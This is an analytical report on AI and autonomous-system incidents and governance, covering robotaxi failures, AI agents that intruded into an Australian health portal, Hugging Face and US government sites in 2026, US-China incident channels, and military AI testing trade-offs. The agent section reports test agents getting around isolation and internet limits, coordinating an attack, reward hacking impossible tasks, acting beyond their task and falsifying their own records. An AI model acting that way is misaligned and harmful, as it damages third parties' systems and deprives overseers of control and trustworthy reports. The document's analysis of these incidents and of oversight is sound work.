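In early 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's account in The Verge Today, the car had braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph. That would have removed almost nine-tenths of the energy of the impact, compared with about 5% for the Cruise car. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Federal investigators also looked into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct this.

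That same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many first requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that cars stood waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service. Crash rates per mile do not measure this kind of failure, in which many cars need help at the same time. If 1,000 cars request help at once and 50 employees each take a minute per request, the last car waits 20 minutes.

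### The Xiaomi crash and China's new rules

The Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, has a level 2 driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and stay ready to take over, so the car is not driverless. On 29 March 2025, an SU7 crashed on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three people. According to Xiaomi's first account, as reported by Fortune (2025), the driver had switched the system on less than 20 minutes before the crash, and it had issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel.

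The car was travelling at 116 km/h before the crash, the South China Morning Post reported. Caixin's *State Reins In Autonomous Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) says it hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h shortly after alerting the driver to take control. The driver was formally in charge but had almost no time to act after the alert. At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres every second, so an inattentive driver has little chance to recognise the danger and steer around it.

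Less than three weeks later, China's industry ministry summoned nearly 60 representatives of the car industry and told them to stop using terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertising for these systems, according to Business Today's *China bans ‘Smart Driving’ and ‘Autonomous Driving’ claims in auto ads* (2025). Carmakers must also get approval before they test features on customers' cars or send software updates to those cars, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

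The advertising rule addresses a cause of automation bias that better software cannot remove, since drivers who have bought "autonomous driving" have a reason to look away. The rule on updates can delay repairs as well as risky new features. The soldiers at Dhahran died one day before corrected Patriot software arrived, so a regulator needs a fast procedure for approving urgent fixes.

### A hundred taxis stop in Wuhan

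On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers. According to GDN Online, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries, the outlet added, and passengers could open the doors, though some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

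The police blamed a "system malfunction", according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). A recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue". In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said that a communication breakdown was the more likely cause when so many cars stop together. These accounts do not establish which component failed or why the cars could not at least pull over. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, outsiders could read a detailed technical report, although Cruise had blacked out parts of it.

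The official response is also uncertain. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article for investors, reports that China stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide on 29 April because of the stoppage. This claim has much weaker support than the stoppage itself, which the police confirmed.

The Wuhan stoppage was a common-mode failure, and it comes closer to a strategic vulnerability than any of the other road failures here. It also shows how hard it is to choose what a car should do when something goes wrong. Stopping is usually safer for a single car, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the Wuhan cars should have moved. When 100 cars stop at once, they can block ambulances, and during an evacuation or a war they could also block troops. If the cars depend on one network, an enemy could cause the same stoppage on purpose by disabling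 it.

### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Harm | Cars | Disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | One severe injury | 1 | Left out the dragging | One company lost its permits after 22 days |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | One minor injury | 1 | Gave its account of the car's speed | Federal investigation |
| Xiaomi, 2025 | Three deaths | 1 | Gave an early account of the alerts | National rules within three weeks |
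| Wuhan, 2026 | No reported injuries | At least 100 | "Network issue" | Police statement, and reportedly a national halt to new permits |

One injury helped to end Cruise's business, while the crash that killed three people led to rules for the whole industry but did not close Xiaomi's car business. The amount of harm therefore does not explain the different outcomes. They differed partly because Cruise concealed information, and partly because it depended on a permit that one agency could suspend immediately, whereas Xiaomi sold ordinary cars with an extra feature.

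If the report of a national halt is correct, Chinese regulators reacted more to the number of cars that failed together in Wuhan than to the harm they did. That would be sensible, because a shared network can fail again in any city that uses it, whereas a crash caused by an unusual sequence of events may never recur. China's ministry could also impose rules on every manufacturer within weeks, while California's DMV controlled permits only in that state. National rules made that quickly can spread a mistaken lesson as well as a correct one.

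### One firm or a whole technology?

Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found no rise in Americans' fear of self-driving cars after a GM Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The share who said they would be afraid to ride in one was 68% in January 2023, 66% in January 2024 and 61% a year later. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two figures. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* called the crash a major setback for the entire industry in January 2024, but the surveys do not support this.

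An earlier accident did coincide with a change in opinion. In March 2018 an Uber test car with an inattentive safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In AAA's surveys, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A Tesla driver using driver assistance also died that March, so we cannot attribute the increase to the Uber accident alone. The largest recent jump, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, came before the Cruise crash, which suggests that people's fears depend on more than single accidents.

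Use of driverless cars grew even though most people remained afraid of them. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Its ridership doubled about every five months in a period that included the Cruise crash. A small group of willing passengers can fill a fleet of a few thousand cars, so rapid growth does not mean the public has changed its mind. Waymo may also have gained customers because Cruise was gone.

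Orders for Xiaomi's SU7 initially fell 55% in April 2025, to about 36,000, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). Some of the decline probably came from a dispute over how Xiaomi had marketed one version of the car. The crash also raised concerns beyond driver assistance. Regulators began drafting rules for door handles after it, and pressure for those rules grew in October, when bystanders could not open the doors of another SU7 during a fatal fire, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

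In these cases, the company that had the accident suffered most of the commercial damage. Regulators can still extend the consequences to that company's competitors, as China's did with the advertising rules. A failure at a shared supplier or network may also affect several companies at once, which would give customers less reason to blame only one of them.

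## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and channels between states

A government that finds an AI agent in its computers may not know who sent it or whether anyone meant it to be there, whereas police at a driverless-car accident can see which company runs the car. In 2026, agents from American AI companies entered an Australian health portal, broke into the company Hugging Face and took actions nobody had asked for on US government websites. These agents ran on current language models, so the cases are more direct evidence about AI than the failures of older, rule-based software.

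### The incidents from June to September

On 18 June, during an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI agent had trouble finding figures on public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, it then entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, read internal files and login details, and saved files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

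The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

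Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, which makes this a case of reward hacking. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get past. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task but still joined in.

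Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant and let the tests resume.

Agents from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, have also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

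On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Others found access keys at the Department of Education but gathered only public data. Both agencies reported no harm. Hours later, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models.

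Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this finding. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Transluce saw further uncontrolled activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, but could not clearly tie all of it to OpenAI.

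These incidents vary widely in seriousness. Reposting public data is barely a security problem, and the Medicare agent apparently accessed no sensitive patient information. The attack on Hugging Face was a large intrusion into a company that many AI developers depend on.

### How Australia found out

OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, when it reviewed old training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That was 84 days after the breach and between ten and 40 days after the company learned of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and raised it at the United Nations General Assembly.

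A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said nobody called a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact.

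Checking the facts can justify a delay of a few days, but it is a weak excuse for several weeks, because OpenAI had already shown that it could act faster. It linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. However, Hugging Face had gone public by then, so OpenAI had much less to gain from waiting.

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age. For Australia, this is probably the most worrying thing the committee heard, because a hostile intelligence service would not have reported its own access and might have stayed in the portal for as long as it liked.

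The committee also heard that OpenAI agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more cases. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any Australian breach. Australia has to rely largely on what the two companies report, because they hold the records.

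Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims at once, even with incomplete information. He said real-time monitoring had already allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The federal government set up a task force and began checking whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It is also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

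It is too early to measure the breach's effect on public trust. JWS Research surveyed Australians in August, before they knew about the breach, and found that 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The government still wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

### Telling an accident from an attack

A state that discovers an intrusion needs to know who ran the agent, whether a person ordered the break-in, and what that person wanted. Hugging Face could not answer any of these questions at first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events and identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent, but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the intrusion to the police. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible,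 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Identifying the model would not have shown whether an intelligence service was behind the break-in, because intelligence services can use the same commercial model as everyone else. OpenAI also expects freely available models to reach similar abilities soon.

The target and method give some indication of whether an intrusion was espionage or an accident. Few spies would risk discovery for statistics on skin medicines, and a careful one would probably not send hundreds of agents to attack a company over a weekend. But an attacker can make an intrusion look accidental, and accidents can also affect sensitive targets. The Medicare agent also read login details, which a spy would want.

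The company's own records are better evidence because they contain the person's instructions and the agent's written reasoning. METR studied about 1,300 such transcripts, but its researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The agents had also tried to falsify their own records, and METR found small false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. An ally may accept such evidence despite its flaws, but a rival government could suspect that someone had edited it.

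Simply calling the intrusion an accident is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty government would say the same. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is worth much more, since an attacker seldom wants to reveal a successful break-in. Suppose the victim at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and that attackers send an early warning in 2% of cases to appear innocent. The victim's conclusion then depends on how often companies warn the victims of real accidents:

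| What the victim sees | Chance of an attack if companies report 50% of accidents | Chance of an attack if companies report 95% of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| An early warning | 4% | 2% |
| No warning | 66% | 95% |

Better reporting makes a warning slightly more reassuring and the absence of one much more alarming, which is dangerous when a company gives no warning because it does not know what its agents have done. OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare breach for at least six weeks, so a duty to report known incidents would not have produced a warning in June. Companies also have to monitor their agents well enough to notice a breach quickly.

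### If the victim had been a rival

Australia, an American ally, responded with a hearing and an investigation. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government network, Chinese officials would have found software from an American company with Pentagon contracts running commands and reading login details. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explains that even without AI, a state that finds an intruder tends to assume it is preparing for sabotage, because spying and preparing for sabotage begin with the same steps.

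If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Washington could truthfully say that it was not involved. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's action only if it instructed, directed or controlled that action. Beijing might not believe the denial, just as Washington would probably doubt a similar one if it found a Chinese company's agent in an American power plant's network.

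In peacetime, the result would most likely be an angry protest, sanctions or a retaliatory hack. The danger would be greater if the agent had reached a military or electricity network during a crisis. Hoffman and Kim warned that a government may strike early if it no longer trusts its critical systems to work. A quick explanation might also have been unavailable. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect it to its own agents. Until then, even an honest American government might have received a mistaken denial if it had asked OpenAI.

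### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable problem with ships and aircraft in the 1960s, when their crews regularly harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Either side could have mistaken a reckless captain's manoeuvre for the start of an attack.

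The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required commanders to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay clear of the other navy's formations, and use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each government also had to give several days' warning of exercises that would endanger ships or aircraft, pass on information about collisions through its naval attachés, and meet the other every year to review how the rules were working.

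The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. It had no inspectors and did not need them, because a captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. The rules could make misunderstandings rarer, but they could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had sailed through Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

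Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). When an unmanned ship or drone does something threatening, the other side has no crew to ask about it and may not know whether a commander ordered it or the software failed. The agreement would set out how such systems should behave near foreign forces and give governments a way to discuss incidents. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

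The proposal suits drones better than software agents. Warships fly flags and other captains can watch them, but an agent inside a computer network is usually invisible until somebody searches for it. AI companies could label the internet traffic from their tests and publish an emergency contact, so that a victim who noticed something odd would know whom to call. But an agent that acts through another company's servers may lose the label, and a spy could copy the label.

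### The Political Declaration on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing governments promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train staff to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. They also promise to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

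These measures would make several kinds of military accident less likely, and the promise about training addresses the problem of the Patriot crews. But the declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections or procedure for reporting an accident to another state. It also covers only armed forces, so it would not have applied to a company's tests of its own agents.

### The US-China incident channel

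US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The negotiators kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm that Beijing had agreed to a hotline and referred the question to other departments (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

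Both governments announced the channel after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two statements:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
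| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese statement does not use the term. The missing definition of an incident matters more than the difference in names, since neither passage says what a government has to report.

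Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested possible thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could give officials too many trivial alerts, but it would also give them regular practice and let them disclose a harmless intrusion before the victim found it and suspected something worse.

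Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

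Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is one minister's account in a television interview, and "major" is open to interpretation. The agreement would not have prevented any of the agents' break-ins, because no armed force was using the agents, or helped with the Chinese cargo ship, because people made every decision in that case.

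United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of their trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Frequent technical messages about minor incidents could help build that habit. Attaching the AI dialogue to trade negotiations gives it regular meetings and senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt it.

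### Secrecy, verification and private companies

Governments and companies both have reasons to hide their accidents. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully answer an accusation about executives. A government would have even more to lose if a report exposed a secret military system or an intelligence operation.

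A useful first alert could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent has stopped and whom to call, without describing the model or the weakness it exploited. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful in periods of tension, but that whether it survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The objection that nobody can verify a report is harder to answer. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, covering which models and safeguards were involved and whether the agents deceived anyone. But it acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. That is too slow for a crisis, though narrower inquiries could establish some basic facts sooner. A victim can also check part of an alert itself. If the alert names the files an agent read and when, the victim can compare these details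 with its own logs. A match shows that the sender knows what happened, but a spy would know that too. The alert is therefore most convincing when it arrives early and leads the victim to damage it had not found.

The channel also binds only governments, while companies ran all of the agents described here. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems, but the leaders cannot share what a company has not told them. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and technical staff to handle the reports. OpenAI said after the wiki incident that the industry had no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

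If reporting is compulsory, a company that expects punishment may search less thoroughly for its agents' mistakes. A law could reduce this risk by penalising late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. It would also need to count the deadline from when the company first suspects a breach. If the deadline were counted only from when the company understood all the facts, OpenAI could have argued that its September email to Australia was on time.

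## Speed against safety in military adoption: the United States and China

A channel for reporting AI accidents helps only after something has gone wrong. A government can prevent some accidents by testing its systems longer before using them, but its forces go without them in the meantime, and a rival may get ahead. In January 2026 the Pentagon chose speed and listed testing as a possible obstacle. China's leaders also want to adopt military AI quickly, and outsiders know far less about how Chinese forces test it than about how American forces do.

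### The case for caution

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepts that American forces should have better technology than their opponents, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. A strong military deters attacks by influencing an opponent's decision to launch them, so deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that may spend less on safety. Danzig expects the American military to lose control of some of what it builds, and thinks keeping a human in the loop will be of "little and declining benefit".

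His forecast is so broad that almost any accident would confirm it, and he admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. His more specific advice is that the military should plan for accidents as it plans for attacks, design systems that recover easily from failure, and agree with opponents on reporting systems and contingency plans. He points to insecure computer networks as evidence that adding controls to a technology is extremely expensive once a military depends on it.

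Paul Scharre argues that rivalry could increase the risk, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he denies that countries are in an AI arms race in the usual sense. One scholarly definition requires military budgets to grow by more than 10% a year, when 4–5% is normal, and AI research accounted for only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. Spending has probably risen a lot since. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a Harvard study group, cites estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will grow by about 33% a year to reach $38.8 billion in 2028. That would still be small compared with total military budgets.

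Scharre's warning applies however "race" is defined. Governments that believe they are in a race may shorten their tests to get ahead, and end up with unreliable weapons. He made the same point in an earlier Foreign Affairs article, which CNAS (2019) excerpted, arguing that the perception of a race is more dangerous than falling behind.

His most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. A descending rotor can sink into its own turbulent air and suddenly lose lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this problem but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey lost lift this way and crashed, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in total, and the Pentagon kept the programme going.

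The Osprey programme shows that deadlines can lead a military to skip important tests. It is weaker evidence that races between countries have the same effect, because its manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor.

### The case for speed

Unlike the Osprey example, the Pentagon's AI strategy shows a link to foreign rivalry. The strategy, a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law.

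The strategy also requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It starts seven projects, including one for AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes and another to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report his view that the Pentagon has long used too little AI. The argument for speed is that delay is also dangerous, because soldiers may die without a tool that would have warned them of an attack, and an enemy may be more willing to start a war against a force that looks outdated. For example, corrected Patriot software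 reached Dhahran a day after the Scud attack, and faster delivery would probably have saved lives.

Hegseth's strategy still calls for testing, in the form of continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days. Ding's criticism of slow software development suggests that such experiments can catch faults that years of office work miss. A long programme can also be badly tested. Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to enter service, yet the Pentagon started production before the first test flight.

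But operators can only report faults they encounter and recognise, and a rare failure may not appear in ordinary use. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. A team that runs 100 trials a day would need a month to meet the first standard and most of a year to meet the second. If a new model replaces the old one every 30 days, testers must start counting again each time, because versions can differ as much as Claude's did in Vals AI's test.

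The article *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the strategy treats speed and oversight as opposites, which makes oversight an exception that officials can negotiate away. The article points to Chauncey Starr, who worked on the atomic bomb, believed President Truman was right to use it, and lived through the nuclear arms race. Even so, his methods set limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the United States developed its safety standards for nuclear systems during the Cold War, so a real arms race did not prevent it from having them.

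### What a year of testing is worth

Whether to wait depends on four quantities: the cost of delay (*C*), the chance of a serious accident without further testing (*p*₀), the chance after testing (*p*₁), and the loss from an accident (*L*). Waiting pays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Suppose delaying deployment by a year for testing does 10 units of harm, measured in lives, money or lost deterrence, and the testing reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. If an accident would do 200 units of harm, testing prevents an expected 12 units, which is worth the delay. If an accident would do only 100 units, testing prevents an expected 6, and the military should not wait. Testing and deploying immediately are equally good when an accident would do about 167 units of harm.

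A full year is rarely the only option. Testers tend to find the commonest faults early, so the first months are usually the most valuable. The following example keeps the same start and end points but assumes that each quarter of testing removes less risk than the one before:

| Time spent testing | Chance of an accident | Cost of delay | Net gain if an accident costs 100 | Net gain if an accident costs 200 |
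|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 7% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 5.5% | 5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 9 months | 4.6% | 7.5 | −2.1 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 4% | 10 | −4 | 2 |

If the loss is 100, some testing is better than none, but a full year is too long. If the loss is 200, six months of testing is better than a year. People who argue only over whether to test or deploy can therefore miss the best choice, which may be a short delay to address the worst faults.

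Nobody knows a new AI system's true accident rate, how much testing would reduce the risk, or how much harm a delay would cause. Scharre observes that military engineers did not know the Osprey's accident rate when they decided to develop it, since they needed testing to find out. The reduction in risk is uncertain because tests may leave out the situation that later causes an accident. Planners can sometimes estimate the harm from delay by looking at what the older equipment fails to do, but they cannot measure how much deterrence the missing program would have added.

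The loss from an accident is the hardest figure to estimate because a few accidents could be far worse than the rest. If 99 accidents in 100 each cause a loss of 100 units but one leads to a war with a loss of 20,000, the average loss is 299, and a year of testing prevents about 18 units of expected loss instead of 6. Advocates of speed can use the same reasoning. If a year's delay adds one chance in 1,000 of losing such a war, it raises the expected loss by another 20 units. Small, unmeasured chances of disaster can change the result in either direction, which helps to explain why well-informed people disagree.

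The loss from waiting also depends on what the rival does. Suppose that delaying a year for testing loses a state 10 units if its rival deploys at once, but only 3 if the rival also waits. Suppose too that an accident loses it 100, and that testing cuts the chance of one from 10% to 4%. A state that expects its rival to rush should then rush too, because its expected loss is 10 if it rushes and 14 if it waits. If it expects the rival to wait, it should also wait, which lowers its expected loss from 10 to 7. Both states are therefore better off if both wait, but if each wrongly expects the other to rush, both will rush and neither will gain by waiting alone, as Scharre fears.

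If getting ahead is worth an extra 5 units, however, a government that rushes while its rival waits loses only 5, and both governments will rush whatever they expect the other to do. A promise to test would then not be enough, because each side would have a reason to break it.

Scharre wants governments to invest in testing, be open about their procedures where they can, and avoid declaring a race. Talk of a race does the most harm when each side would wait if it trusted the other to wait too. The January strategy therefore carries a risk even if its claim that China is moving quickly is correct, because Chinese planners may read it and move faster in response.

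### What the auditors found

In October 2026 Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its own AI safeguards. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI", and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts.

Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 remained incomplete in April 2026, and that the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts said more cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

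The armed services and agencies carry out most of the safeguards themselves, while the central division provides guidance and training. The Pentagon never planned for three people to review 378 uses of AI, which they could not do. The vacancies make it more likely that each service will interpret the rules differently and repeat another service's mistakes, but they do not prove that nobody is testing the systems.

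GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, processing surveillance data, and support for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report these answers:

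| Answer about the project | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| No requirements matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage. The six teams that found risks may be the more careful ones, since teams have to look for risks to find them. The three uncertain answers are more worrying because monitoring is the main protection against faults that tests missed. That protection is more important for a strategy that relies on learning in the field than for a slower one.

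Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the other 368. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fill its staffing needs and give the council a formal charter. But its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised, and KJZZ reports that neither change was in place by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would make them. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov. One of these is to assign responsibility for identifying the department's AI workforce and set a deadline for doing so.

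### The September hearing and the rule on autonomous weapons

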